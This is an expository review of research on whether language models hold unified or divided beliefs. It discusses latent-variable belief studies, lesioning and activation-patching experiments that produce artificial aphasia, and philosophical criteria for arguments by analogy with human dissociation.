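In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) treat belief as a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that affects many outputs and that a researcher can infer from them. They do not equate the belief with any one answer. They then ask whether a single such variable can predict what a model will do.

They tested nine models in three domains: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. Each domain had 500 cases, and they collected 16 outputs from each model for every case. Three were reports of likelihood, namely a number, a range and a verbal rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions. One was a plain choice, such as whether to screen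 the patient, and the rest presented four thresholds in three different framings. For a threshold of 20%, for example, the model had to

- screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%,
- decide whether to screen if missing a case was four times as costly as an unnecessary test, or
- decide whether to accept a bet that won four points if the patient had the disease and lost one point otherwise.

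Someone who simply maximised the expected result would say yes to all three above 20% and no below it.

Let *z*, between 0 and 1, be the degree of belief that the patient has the disease. For a decision *a*, where 1 means yes, Smolin and Wilder assume that

logit Pr(*a* = 1 | *z*) = α + β logit(*z*),

where logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds. Each decision has its own α, which sets how readily the model says yes, and its own β, which sets how sharply the answer depends on the belief. Neither changes from patient to patient. β must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely, and yes and no are equally likely when logit(*z*) = −α/β. The numerical report fixes the scale, because its average for a given belief must equal *z*. These restrictions matter because a single number could encode any behaviour at all if the curves were flexible enough.

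Smolin and Wilder estimated the curves from one set of cases and tested them on another. For each new patient, they inferred *z* from the three reports and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred *z* from the decisions and predicted the reports. They measured success by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the prediction ranked correctly. Concordance was about 0.8 to 0.95 for capable models, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Neither a second latent variable nor more flexible curves detectably improved the predictions. In the best models, the numerical report alone achieved over 90% of the predictive success of all the other outputs together.

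They also checked whether the models' decisions drew on information that *z* lacked. If they did, knowing the decision should help predict who had the disease even after accounting for *z*. For capable models, it helped very little.

The weaker models appeared less consistent because many needed a stronger belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another framing. A single *z* can produce this difference if the bet has a lower α, though a researcher might mistake it for two opinions about the patient.

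In a further experiment, Smolin and Wilder compared instances of the same model. For each of 30 cases per domain, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 wrote five separate reasoning texts and gave five probability estimates after each. About half the variation in the estimates for a single case came from which reasoning text the model had sampled. Reports usually predicted decisions better when both followed the same reasoning text, though reports that followed a different one still helped. Two instances given the same prompt can therefore reach different degrees of belief. A researcher who takes the warning from one run and the holiday plan from another may be comparing two such instances. Several answers drawn after the same reasoning text are also not independent repetitions.

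These results are good evidence that one variable is enough for these tasks, but weaker evidence against dissociation in general. All 16 outputs were text, and the model reasoned in writing before each one. Nearly every prompt also drew attention to the uncertain event, so even the decisions were closer to direct measures than to asking for a holiday plan without mentioning danger. Smolin and Wilder also didn't choose cases to provoke a conflict. A second belief that affected only one patient in fifty would hardly change their average scores.

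The poor fit in weak models is more likely due to noise than to several beliefs. Random answers also lower concordance, and adding a second variable did not improve the fit for weak models any more than for strong ones.

### The medicine with one belief and with two

In the medicine example, *z* is the model's degree of belief that a particular medicine is dangerous with alcohol. Suppose that β is 2 for both outputs, and α is 2.2 for the direct question and −2.2 for the holiday plan. The model then gives a warning half the time when *z* is 0.25, but *z* must reach 0.75 before it leaves out the wine half the time.

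| Belief that the medicine is dangerous (*z*) | Direct answers that warn | Plans that leave out the wine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 90% |

For a medicine in the middle row, the model warns nine times out of ten and includes the wine tasting nine times out of ten. This split in the results will recur on every retest. Only one belief produces it, just as the easy and hard tests both depended on one quantity *s*.

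If the request for a holiday had changed the belief, *z* itself would be lower in that conversation. Suppose it fell from 0.5 to 0.1. Every output would then fall too, and a direct question in the same conversation would draw a warning only 10% of the time instead of 90%. To test this, a researcher could stop the conversation just before the itinerary and make two copies, then let the model write the plan in one and ask about the medicine in the other, so that neither answer could influence the other. If the model still warned 90% of the time, the holiday had probably not changed its belief, although the question might itself have reminded the model of the danger, which is also the problem with later answers.

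Two beliefs would need two variables, one for the answers and one for the plans. Evidence for them would have to be a pattern that no single *z* can produce. Suppose the model warns about medicine A 90% of the time and medicine B 50% of the time, but leaves the wine out of 10% of the plans for A and 60% of those for B. The two measures rank the medicines in opposite orders. If that result holds up with new wordings, it rules out a single variable, as in state-trace analysis.

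A single pair of medicines might be unusual, so the researcher would want many medicines and several outputs of each kind. The direct measures could include a yes-or-no question, a probability and a rating, and the indirect ones an itinerary, a restaurant booking and a shopping list for a party. If there are two beliefs, each measure should predict the others in its group well and those in the other group poorly, with a concordance of perhaps 0.9 within the groups and 0.6 between them. Noise alone would not produce this pattern, because it would lower the figures within the groups too. A second variable should also improve predictions for medicines not used to fit the curves.

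The second variable might still not be a belief about danger. It could reflect how strongly the model associates each medicine with illness serious enough to rule out a holiday, or how much weight it gives to the user's enjoyment. The researcher could test this by adding evidence to the conversation, such as a notice that a new version of the tablet is safe with alcohol. The notice should change a belief about danger but not a general eagerness to please. She would also have to run these tests on copies of one conversation, because a split that appears only between conversations could be a disagreement between two instances.

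## Damaging parts of a model to find separate systems

Language models are much better suited than people to experiments that damage one part at a time. Broca and Wernicke could not choose which part of a patient's brain to damage. A stroke destroys whatever tissue one blood vessel supplied, no two patients lose quite the same tissue, and survivors often relearn some of the abilities they lost. A researcher with access to a language model's weights avoids all of these problems, because she can disable one component (a "lesion", by analogy with brain damage), run her tests, restore the component exactly, and move on to the next.

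A researcher chooses some components, such as attention heads, and disables them, usually by setting their output to zero. She then tests the damaged model on two abilities, perhaps grammar and factual recall. She repeats the tests after disabling an equal number of components at random, because a model that has lost 5% of its components may get worse at everything, especially the hardest tasks.

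In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) explain that a component's output is seldom zero in normal use, so setting it to zero gives the rest of the model input unlike anything it received in training. Performance may fall for that reason alone. Activation patching is a gentler method that replaces a component's activity with its activity on a slightly different prompt. For example, to find out what makes a model continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are", a researcher can insert activity recorded during "The key on the cabinet", which is normal for the component but wrong for the prompt.

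### Artificial aphasia

Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage. Broca's aphasia reduces speech to short phrases that often lack small words, while Wernicke's aphasia leaves speech fluent but with little meaning. Several teams have tried to produce these conditions in models.

In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used patients' speech to choose which parts of a model to damage. One of their two models, OLMoE, has 64 small subnetworks called experts in each of its 16 layers, and uses eight per layer for each word. They trained one copy further on speech from people with Broca's aphasia and another on speech from people with Wernicke's aphasia, and ranked the experts by their contribution to that training. They then overwrote the top-ranked experts in the original model with random numbers,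 up to 2% of all experts (about 20).

They tested the models with the Western Aphasia Battery, which clinicians use to assess spontaneous speech, comprehension, repetition and naming. They kept only the items that work as text and rescaled the results to the usual total of 100. A person who scores below 93.8 counts as aphasic. The undamaged models scored between 93.97 and 94.82, just above that cutoff.

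Damaging the chosen components lowered the score more than damaging the same number of random ones, both in OLMoE and in OLMo, a similar model without experts, so the amount of damage cannot explain the whole effect. But an expert that OLMoE seldom uses would have contributed little to the extra training, so the ranking probably favoured experts that the model uses often. A fairer control would damage random experts that the model uses as often as the chosen ones.

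The evidence for two distinct kinds of damage is weaker. In OLMo, the Broca and Wernicke lesions led to similar scores. In OLMoE, the Wernicke lesion lowered the score further, but a lower total may only mean more severe damage. Shallice's warning about patients applies here too. To show two kinds of damage, each lesion would have to leave the model better at some task than the other lesion does. Sample replies do differ in kind, though a few examples are weak evidence. When asked "How are you today?", OLMoE gave little more than a "yes" after the Broca lesion, whereas the Wernicke lesions led to repetitive or irrelevant text.

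Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, worked through the layers of five models with about a billion parameters each, rather than choosing components for their effects. They zeroed between 25% and 100% of the weights in one of seven parts at a time and collected 112,426 outputs on the Text Aphasia Battery, a test designed for text-only models. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked symptoms in these outputs, in 5,000 responses from people with aphasia and in 1,000 from people without it.

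| Symptom | Human responses | Damaged models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

Damaging the attention parts produced a somewhat different mixture of symptoms from damaging the feed-forward parts, which process each word's representation separately. But the symptoms rarely combined as they do in patients. In a smaller set of texts labelled by speech specialists, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in people, while only three pairs did in models. Fifty of the 306 human texts fitted a classical syndrome, and none of the 255 model texts did.

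The rarity of some symptoms may explain part of this difference. A symptom that appears in 0.3% of outputs would occur less than once in 255 texts on average, so it could rarely appear alongside another symptom. The software also always picked the most probable next word, which makes repetitive loops more likely. Even so, the contrast is large enough to support Roll and colleagues' conclusion that human syndromes depend heavily on how people learn and process language, and that damage to any language system would not necessarily produce them.

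### Circuits that can be isolated but overlap

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched directly for the right damage. Eleven models told the story of Cinderella and explained how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, two tasks that clinicians also give to patients. A classifier trained mainly on 2,584 human transcripts labelled each answer as resembling healthy speech, a type of aphasia or a "model scramble", such as a string of stray brackets.

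The search first disabled each attention head individually and ranked the heads by how much more the model's answer resembled the target, such as Broca's aphasia. It then disabled heads together in that order until the classifier gave the target a probability above 50%, and restored any that did not need to be disabled. The search succeeded in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and target, including 15 of 22 for Broca's aphasia and 17 of 22 for Wernicke's. With 101 of its 1,600 heads disabled, Llama-2-13B produced only "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me." as its story.

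The same damaged model still answered "yes" when asked if it knew the story, like a patient who knows what he wants to say but can't say it. This split between claiming to know the story and telling it was partly a product of the selection, because the search had rejected any lesion after which the model answered "no". The split may also have arisen because saying "yes" is much easier than telling a story.

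The paper concludes both that language functions can be isolated in distinct circuits and that the circuits are densely entangled. The second conclusion has better support. The Broca and Wernicke lesions of the same model typically shared 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion, and across all pairs the overlap was three times what chance would produce. When disabling a head made an answer more Broca-like, it usually made the answer more Wernicke-like too, with a typical rank correlation of 0.93.

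The lesions also did general harm, reducing the typical score on 15 short comprehension and repetition questions from 8.5 to 4, but the intended type of aphasia appeared in only 1 of 184 answers to other prompts. A lesion that disabled a system for grammar should have damaged grammar across prompts. The search seems to have found sets of heads whose removal pushed one particular answer across the classifier's threshold. One answer counted as a successful "Broca" case was "You have to ask for it!", which is a complete sentence.

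Steering, the method Kouwenhoven and colleagues used on the word "thinks", separated the two types better. The researchers found the pattern that distinguished an undamaged model's activity on patients' transcripts from its activity on healthy speech, and added that pattern while the model wrote. On new prompts, at least one of two experts recognised Broca's aphasia in 44 of 76 answers steered towards it and in 13 of 77 steered towards Wernicke's. At least one recognised Wernicke's aphasia in 44 of the 77 answers steered towards it and in 9 of the 76 steered towards Broca's. The models evidently represent some difference between the two kinds of speech, but a model that can distinguish two styles of text could produce this result without having separate systems for grammar and meaning.

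An attempt to reverse the damage shows why random controls matter. Removing a lesion's own aphasia pattern from the damaged model's activity stopped the answer from counting as aphasic in 53 of 54 cases, but removing a random pattern did the same in 50 or 51. Of the 53 answers that no longer counted as aphasic, 52 were scrambled, so removing the aphasia pattern rarely, if ever, restored normal language.

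### Grammar and the use of language

Hanna and colleagues used five language models to test the claim that, in the brain, grammar and word meaning depend on a different network from reasoning and world knowledge. They wanted components that were sufficient for a task as well as necessary. For each of ten tasks in each model, they looked for the smallest circuit (a set of connections between components) that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance when all other connections carried activity from an altered prompt.

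They measured this with a faithfulness score,

*F* = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(altered)) / (*m*(full) − *m*(altered)),

where *m* is performance with the circuit alone, with the altered prompt, or with the full model. For the prompt about keys, *m* is the probability of plural verbs minus that of singular ones. If it is 0.8 for the full model, −0.6 for the altered prompt and 0.59 for the circuit, *F* is 1.19/1.4, or 0.85.

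Five of the tasks tested form, such as making an invented noun plural, and the other five tested use, such as naming a country's capital. The circuits gave little sign of a single grammar network. Two form circuits typically shared 15% of their combined connections, compared with 11% for a form circuit and a use circuit. These figures are low partly because the measure is strict. The circuits for naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country shared only 43%, although the two tasks are almost the same.

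Hanna and colleagues found a clearer difference when they ran one task's circuit on another task. A form circuit typically preserved 11% of performance on another form task, and a use circuit preserved 14% on another use task. When the circuit and the task came from different groups, the typical figures were 1% and 5%. This suggests that tasks of the same kind have something in common, but that each circuit is mostly specific to its own task. Answering a question about a medicine and planning a holiday would therefore almost certainly have different circuits, whether or not the model had a single belief about the medicine.

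### A stage the model never had

A researcher can also use a model that lacks a component from the start, instead of looking for one to remove. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) did this in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* to study how people name pictures. A long-standing theory holds that people first select a word and then assemble its sounds. LLaVA 1.6, a model that can process pictures, selects word fragments and has no stage for assembling sounds. If the two human stages are separate, patients and the model should tend to make errors of meaning ("dog" for "cat") on the same pictures, but this should not hold for errors of sound ("mat" for "cat").

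The researchers based their prediction on the missing stage, but they still had to damage LLaVA, which they did by adding random noise to its weights. They compared its responses to 175 pictures with those of 88 stroke patients. For six of the eight response categories, including correct answers, the model's and patients' results correlated across pictures at between 0.32 and 0.50. For the other two, the correlations were only 0.11 (real words that sounded like the target) and 0.08 (invented words unlike the target).

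An important advantage of this design is that researchers can't create a known absence by searching for the most convenient lesion. However, the results don't fit the theory neatly. Invented words that resembled the target correlated at 0.35, even though sound also defines this category. Yang and colleagues had left that prediction open, and they suggest that uncertainty about meaning determines which pictures cause these errors.

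They also rely on some correlations being significant and others not. The 95% interval for the correlation is 0.17 to 0.46 for errors of meaning and −0.04 to 0.26 for words that sounded like the target, so the difference between the two correlations is uncertain. Fifty repetitions with different noise gave nearly identical correlations, but every repetition used the same pictures and patients, so they don't show how the results would change with other pictures.

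### How the method can produce the result

Choosing components for their effect on one task can by itself make two tasks appear to rely on separate systems. Suppose a model has 1,000 attention heads, disabling any one of them has no real effect on two tests, and noise gives each measured effect a standard deviation of 2 points. Disabling any one of the 20 heads that seem most important for the first test will appear to lower that test's score by 4.8 points on average, with no average effect on the second. This is regression to the mean again, and retesting the same heads on new questions would reveal it.

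A retest cannot show whether the differences between heads are organised into separate systems. If each head matters by a random amount to each test, a search will find some heads that matter more for the first test and others that matter more for the second, and both differences will appear again on a retest. One control is to divide the questions of a single test into two arbitrary halves, search for heads that matter for only one half, and then retest with new wordings. If that search succeeds just as well, a split between the original tests is weak evidence of separate systems.

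Comparisons between the errors of damaged models and those of patients also need a control. Many kinds of damage could make "dog" a likely error for "cat", because models learn from human text in which the two words occur in similar sentences. A patient might make the same error for a different reason.

Sometimes a damaged model seems to resemble brain-damaged patients because of the method used to compare them. In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) trained statistical models to predict where a stroke patient's brain damage was from the patient's errors, then used those models to predict lesions from the errors of a damaged LLaVA. They compared each predicted lesion with the average lesion of the five patients whose errors were most similar to LLaVA's. The predicted lesion matched these patients better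 than random patients in 67% of the picture-naming conditions and 68% of the sentence-completion conditions, where chance would give about half.

But the predictors had learned from those same patients. Even with random error rates as input, they should still tend to predict damage like that of patients with similar errors. Such a test would show how much of the 67% depends on the language models. Fridriksson and colleagues found that errors of meaning and errors of sound pointed to different brain pathways, but they acknowledge that their predictors may have learned this pattern from the patients. Two of them have stakes in companies that hold patents on the method.

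### An experiment on one belief

These studies test abilities, and two abilities can be separable even if they draw on the same belief. Someone with Broca's aphasia may be unable to say that the house is on fire and still believe it. Similarly, a lesion that stopped a model from warning about a medicine might have removed its information about the danger, or only its ability to write the warning.

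To investigate the belief itself, a researcher could use activation patching with pairs of prompts that differ only in the medicine. One medicine is dangerous with alcohol, and the other is harmless and equally familiar to the model. She records the model's activations on the prompt with the harmless medicine. She then runs the prompt with the dangerous one, replacing the activations of a few components at a time with the recorded ones. She measures how this changes the log-odds of a warning and the log-odds of an activity without wine at a fixed point in the itinerary. Log-odds can reveal a shift even if the model almost always chooses the wine tasting.

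She should choose components using only the direct answers for half of the medicines, then test how damaging them affects both answers and plans for the other half. She should then repeat this, choosing components using only the plans. Suppose damaging the components chosen by answers lowers the log-odds of a warning by 3 and those of a wine-free plan by 0.1, while damaging the components chosen by plans lowers the log-odds of a warning by 0.1 and those of a wine-free plan by 2. This is a double dissociation, and it would hold up with new medicines and in a comparison with random components.

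This result would still not establish that the model has two beliefs. The search may have found late components that turn a single belief into a warning or an itinerary, much as a telephone and a printer connected to one computer can fail separately. The researcher would have to look in earlier layers for a patch that changes both outputs. Even that could be misleading, because a patch that in effect replaces one medicine's name with the other's would change everything the model writes about it. An informative patch would change the warning and the wine in the itinerary, but not the model's answers about what the medicine treats or its other side effects.

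Such a patch would be good evidence for a single belief, especially if it also worked in reverse, so that activity from the dangerous medicine made the model warn about the harmless one and leave out the wine. Random patches that disturb the activity equally should not have these effects. Failing to find a shared patch would be weaker evidence for two beliefs, because models can have spare components that perform the same function. When Roll and colleagues disabled parts of single layers in a model with seven billion parameters, they detected no symptoms.

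## What an analogy with human dissociation must show to count as evidence

A researcher who finds a patch that removes a model's warnings about a medicine but leaves its holiday plans unchanged has learned something about the model, but does not yet know whether the model resembles TJ. Someone who compares a model with a divided person may be making any of three claims, each of which needs more evidence than the one before.

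- The model's answers split. The two measures disagree in a way that chance, familiar items, a change of context or a single degree of belief would not produce.
- The split comes from separate internal states. The information that drives the model's answers about the danger is separate from whatever drives its plans.
- Those states are organised as they are in people. Whatever keeps them apart works like something that divides human minds, such as a severed corpus callosum.

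The split alone is enough to matter to a user who takes the tablet, because the itinerary is dangerous whatever goes on inside the model. The other two claims matter to anyone who wants to know why the split happened, or who hopes to apply what psychologists have learned from studying people.

### How a likeness supports a conclusion

An argument by analogy starts from known similarities between two things and concludes that something true of one is probably, or at least plausibly, true of the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from 1934, when the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing whether drugs with a chemical structure like morphine's relieved spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might also share morphine's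 narcotic effects, and later tests on animals and people showed that it was an effective painkiller.

Counting similarities is a poor way to judge arguments from analogy. The philosopher Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", among swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", among line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so.

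The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed stricter conditions. The shared features must be causally related, in the familiar case, to the feature we want to infer in the new case. The new case must also not be known to lack the familiar case's essential properties and causal relations. For example, physicists once modelled heat conduction on fluid flow, and Hesse held that this analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat is not conserved.

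Both conditions may be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin predicted that pointed rods would attract lightning. He based this on twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory, although he knew of no causal link between those properties and attraction to points. A difference that defeats one argument may also be irrelevant to another. Paul Bartha's later account allows for both points. It requires a clear connection, causal or otherwise, between the shared features and the inferred one in the familiar case, and some reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the new case. A difference counts against the argument only if it bears on that connection.

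We know why TJ's responses disagreed because a surgeon had cut the path between her hemispheres and the other tests tied her failures to that cut. A model that warns about a medicine and then plans a wine tasting shows a similar disagreement, but without the facts that made TJ's informative. The model also differs critically from TJ because its warning and its plan come through one channel. It could still be divided, but to show this, a researcher has to find a barrier in the model that blocks information about the danger, as the cut blocked information between TJ's hemispheres.

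Models also learn from text in which people describe their own lapses and contradictions. A model that had only learned how people write would often resemble them on the surface, and so would a model that was divided as they are. This resemblance is therefore weak evidence for one explanation over the other.

A weak analogy can still be useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes analogies that make a conclusion more probable from those that only make it worth testing, and puts Schaumann's guess in the second group. The similarity between TJ and the model with the holiday plan also belongs in the second group.

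### What the score refers to

Psychologists have a separate criterion for whether a test measures what its name suggests. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the score. A mercury thermometer is valid because temperature exists and changes in it move the mercury.

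In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin (2027) applies this standard to psychological research on language models. A model may consistently agree that it worries about the future, but anxiety in people presupposes an experience of time, a lasting self and a body that threats can harm, and nobody has established that current models have these. Showing that the answers are statistically consistent does not establish what, if anything, the anxiety score measures. Lin uses the term "measurement phantom" for a regularity in a model's output that researchers mistake for a psychological phenomenon.

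Some of Lin's examples resemble dissociations but have other explanations. Models have agreed both that they are extroverts and that they are introverts, which a general tendency to agree with statements can explain without contradictory beliefs. In another experiment, GPT-4 would not commit itself when researchers asked outright whether a character knew something, but it answered correctly when they asked which was more likely, that the character knew or did not know. This fits the classic pattern of dissociation, in which a person shows knowledge in response to an indirect question but not a direct one, but reluctance to commit can explain it without any division in the model.

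By Borsboom's standard, the gap between a model's answers and its plans measures divided information only if there are two bodies of information and changing each one changes the corresponding score. Testing the causal condition requires an intervention. It is hard to check separately whether the divided information exists, and the best evidence is probably that a researcher can change the supposed state and correctly predict what follows.

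Lin also argues that stronger claims need more kinds of evidence. A researcher who describes a model's behaviour in psychological terms has to show that the scores are reliable and measure what those terms imply. Claiming that the model simulates people also requires a match with human data that holds when the format changes. Claiming that the model explains human thinking requires evidence about its internal processes.

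Lin recommends developing "computational analogs" rather than assuming that human concepts apply. These keep a concept's role in a theory without assuming the human mechanism. For divided knowledge, a suitable analogue might be information that affects one kind of output but doesn't reach another kind to which it is relevant. This definition leaves out consciousness, and a researcher could test it. However, an analogue may only relabel regularities in text, a danger Lin raises as an open question. Lin's own suggestion for anxiety, a combination of uncertain wording, negative language and hesitation, seems open to that objection.

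### The same effect with different errors

Researchers often call a model human-like because a change affects the model and people in the same direction. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how strongly this agreement supports that claim. They gave text versions of 13 psychological tasks to 54 open-weight models and compared the results with data from people who had done the original tasks.

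In one task, participants see a series of letters and decide whether each matches the letter two places earlier. Some letters are lures, which match a nearby letter but not the one two places earlier. People and models both answered "match" more often to lures than to ordinary non-matching letters. But most of the models were barely doing the task. The models answered "match" to 33% of the ordinary non-matching letters, compared with 7% for people, and they accepted true matches only 5 percentage points more often than lures, compared with 37 points for people.

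In the Stroop task, participants name a colour and ignore a word that may name a different one. When the two conflicted, people's accuracy fell from 98% to 93% and the models' fell from 93% to 56%. The models answered with the word on 38% of these trials, compared with 4% for people. The nine models with at least 27 billion parameters came much closer to people on this task, but still accepted far too many ordinary letters in the other task.

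The result most like a human dissociation came from a betting task. Participants judge whether strings of letters follow the rules of an artificial grammar, then bet low or high on each judgement. Psychologists use the bets to measure awareness, because someone who judges well but bets no more on right answers than on wrong ones may not realise that she knows the rules. Of the 54 models, 37 always placed the same bet. One of them, Gemma 3 27B, judged 87% of the strings correctly and always bet low, which in a person would suggest unconscious knowledge.

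Hou and colleagues then labelled the bets A and B, and tried the labels both ways round. Of the 51 models they retested, 30 chose the same letter at least 90% of the time, whichever bet it stood for. The constant bets had mostly reflected a preference for a label. A lack of awareness would also produce constant bets, so only a change that affects just one of these causes could separate them, and the original experiment did not include one.

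Finding a split in both people and models is weak evidence that it has the same cause in both, because many causes produce splits. Comparing what widens, narrows or removes the split in each is more informative. If a researcher tries four changes, each of which could widen the split, narrow it or leave it unchanged, there are 81 possible patterns of results (3⁴). A model is unlikely to match the human pattern by chance, though the probability is higher than 1 in 81 because some changes, such as adding distractions, would widen almost any split. The most useful changes are those for which rival explanations predict different results.

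*CogBattery* is less informative about how far models differ from people. The researchers did not give people the text versions, so adapting the tasks to text may account for some of the differences. In the original Stroop task, for example, people named the colour of the ink, but the models read a written colour label. The researchers also collected only one answer per step from each model, and they did not include closed commercial models or test for contamination.

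The study also offers some evidence about how models' abilities are organised. Hou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five groups, such as working memory and cognitive control, by the area of psychology they came from. If models' abilities were grouped the same way, a model's scores on the other tasks in a group should help to predict its score on the remaining one, even after accounting for its general level. Those scores did help slightly, but about 15% of all 600,600 ways of dividing the tasks into groups of the same sizes did at least as well. In simulations with grouping about as strong as in one human sample, the true groups usually stood out much more clearly. A direct comparison with that sample was inconclusive, so the models may have some human-like grouping, but researchers cannot assume they do.

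### Seven conditions

Nobody has found an acceptable general rule for arguments by analogy. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* explains that philosophers of archaeology and other historical sciences instead use lists of criteria suited to one field. The list below is an attempt at such criteria for dissociations in language models. It synthesizes the arguments and experiments discussed so far, and no single author has proposed it.

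To claim that a model's answers split, a researcher needs a disagreement that

1. remains when the model cannot have read the items,
2. involves a second measure that she has shown to respond to the information in question,
3. returns in fresh samples and new wordings,
4. defeats a fitted rival in which one state drives both measures, and
5. remains when both measures start from the same context.

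To claim that separate states cause the split, she also needs

6. an intervention on the model's internal activity that moves one measure and not the other, by changing the information itself and not just the last steps of writing an answer.

To claim that the states are organised as in people, she needs

7. evidence that the same changes widen, narrow or abolish the split in the model and in people.

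The first five conditions address ordinary explanations for a disagreement. The sixth applies Borsboom's causal requirement, and the seventh requires the similarity to be relevant to the conclusion, as Hesse and Bartha do.

### The holiday plan as an experiment

To test the medicine example, a researcher could invent 120 medicines and write leaflets about them, half of which warn against alcohol. She would then train a copy of a model further on the leaflets, using more of them for some medicines than for others so that the strength of the model's beliefs varied. The medicines would not have appeared in the original training, so she would know exactly what text about each one the model had been trained on. Information learned in brief extra training may behave differently from information learned in the original training, so she should repeat the main tests with real medicines.

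Before looking for a split, she has to check that the plans respond to information about the danger when the model certainly has it, so she puts the warning directly into the request for an itinerary. If the share of plans without wine rises from 10% to 95%, the plans clearly respond. If it rises only to 15%, the plans mostly measure something else, perhaps how travel writers describe wine country, and their disagreement with the answers is weak evidence of divided knowledge. This check serves the same purpose as touching TJ's hand and asking her to point to the spot on that hand.

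She then collects answers and plans from copies of the same conversations, holds back half of the wordings for the final test, and compares a one-belief model of the data with a two-belief model. If a split remains, she uses activation patching. A patch that acts on the information should leave other warnings intact and change every form of the answer, including a yes or no, a rating and a probability. If it changes only one form, she has probably disabled a way of writing the answer.

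| Claim | Result that would support it | Result that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The answers split | With the held-back wordings, answers and plans rank the medicines differently, and two variables predict new medicines better than one | The disagreement disappears with new wordings or within one conversation, or one belief predicts both measures just as well |
| Separate states cause the split | One patch changes the answers and not the plans, and another does the reverse | Patches that change the information behind the answers also change the plans |
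| The states are organised as in people | Changes that widen or close the split in people do the same in the model | The model's split ignores those changes, or depends on changes that make no difference to people |

A result can fail to support a claim without disproving it. For example, if the researcher finds no patch that separates the two measures, she may have looked in the wrong place.

She also has to choose the right human case for comparison. TJ's left hand could register information that her speech lacked, and so could the skin of the students who misidentified voices, if Gur and Sackeim were right. The model shows the reverse pattern, since its open answer contains the danger but its plan does not. It is more like someone who can recite a leaflet's warning against alcohol but still orders wine with dinner because he is thinking about the restaurant. So even a well-supported split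 of this kind would not make the model resemble a split-brain patient.

She could give people the same leaflets and later ask them either to answer questions or to plan a holiday. Suppose she counts how often the plan includes wine when the medicine is one that the person or model usually calls dangerous, and gets these invented results:

| Change to the request | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
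| None | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| A reminder to check the tablets | 5% | 15% | 58% |
| Six extra requirements for the trip | 50% | 80% | 61% |
| A plan in a table instead of prose | 30% | 62% | 10% |

Both models show a dissociation in the same direction as people, and its size is the same in both models. Model A makes the mistake twice as often as people do, but the changes that make people more or less likely to make it have the same effect on the model. The reminder and the extra requirements don't affect Model B, which mostly stops making the mistake when it fills in a table. Its mistake seems to come from a convention of travel prose, so the analogy with human lapses fails.

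Model A's results would still be only moderate evidence for the analogy, because a reminder helps almost any system that has the information. The researcher would learn more from a change whose effect is harder to predict, ideally one that surprised her when she tried it on people. If nobody had published the effect, the model could not have learned it from a description.

### Unfair tests and unfamiliar divisions

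Several researchers worry about the opposite mistake, in which tests designed for people hide what another kind of mind can do. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, distinguishes what a system knows from what it manages to show. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, yet they stare longer at an object that seems to float. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, describe a similar mistake about dogs, which seemed unable to track a reward that an experimenter had moved inside a container. Later work found that the container had distracted them.

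Models can also fail a task because of factors other than the ability being tested. They often fail at arithmetic with long numbers partly because the software splits the digits into uneven chunks, and Voudouris and colleagues report that performance improves greatly when researchers reduce this problem. Mismatched instructions can also lower models' scores. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, discuss a study in which people did better than models on sentences with nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. So if human participants in the medicine experiment practice with feedback, the model's prompt should include something equivalent.

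Some critics also object that researchers hold models to standards that people would fail. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave 117 people questions from nine tests of social and common-sense reasoning. On average, their answers matched the official ones only 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether remarks were supportive, people scored 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Firestone notes that a small child, despite having a human brain, would get a low behaviour score on one scale of how "brain-like" a system is. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for scoring other minds against an inflated idea of human competence.

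This complaint would hold if no human dissociation could meet the seven conditions, but the best ones come close, as far as the conditions apply to people. The evidence for TJ's spoken denial came from one trial, but no single level of feeling would explain why she could match touches on the same hand and not on the opposite one. Surgery was the intervention, although patients were not randomly assigned to it. The voice-recognition experiment falls much further short of the conditions because imperfect measures could explain its result, and many psychologists would agree that it is weaker evidence. The seventh condition also compares the model with what people do on the same task, including their mistakes.

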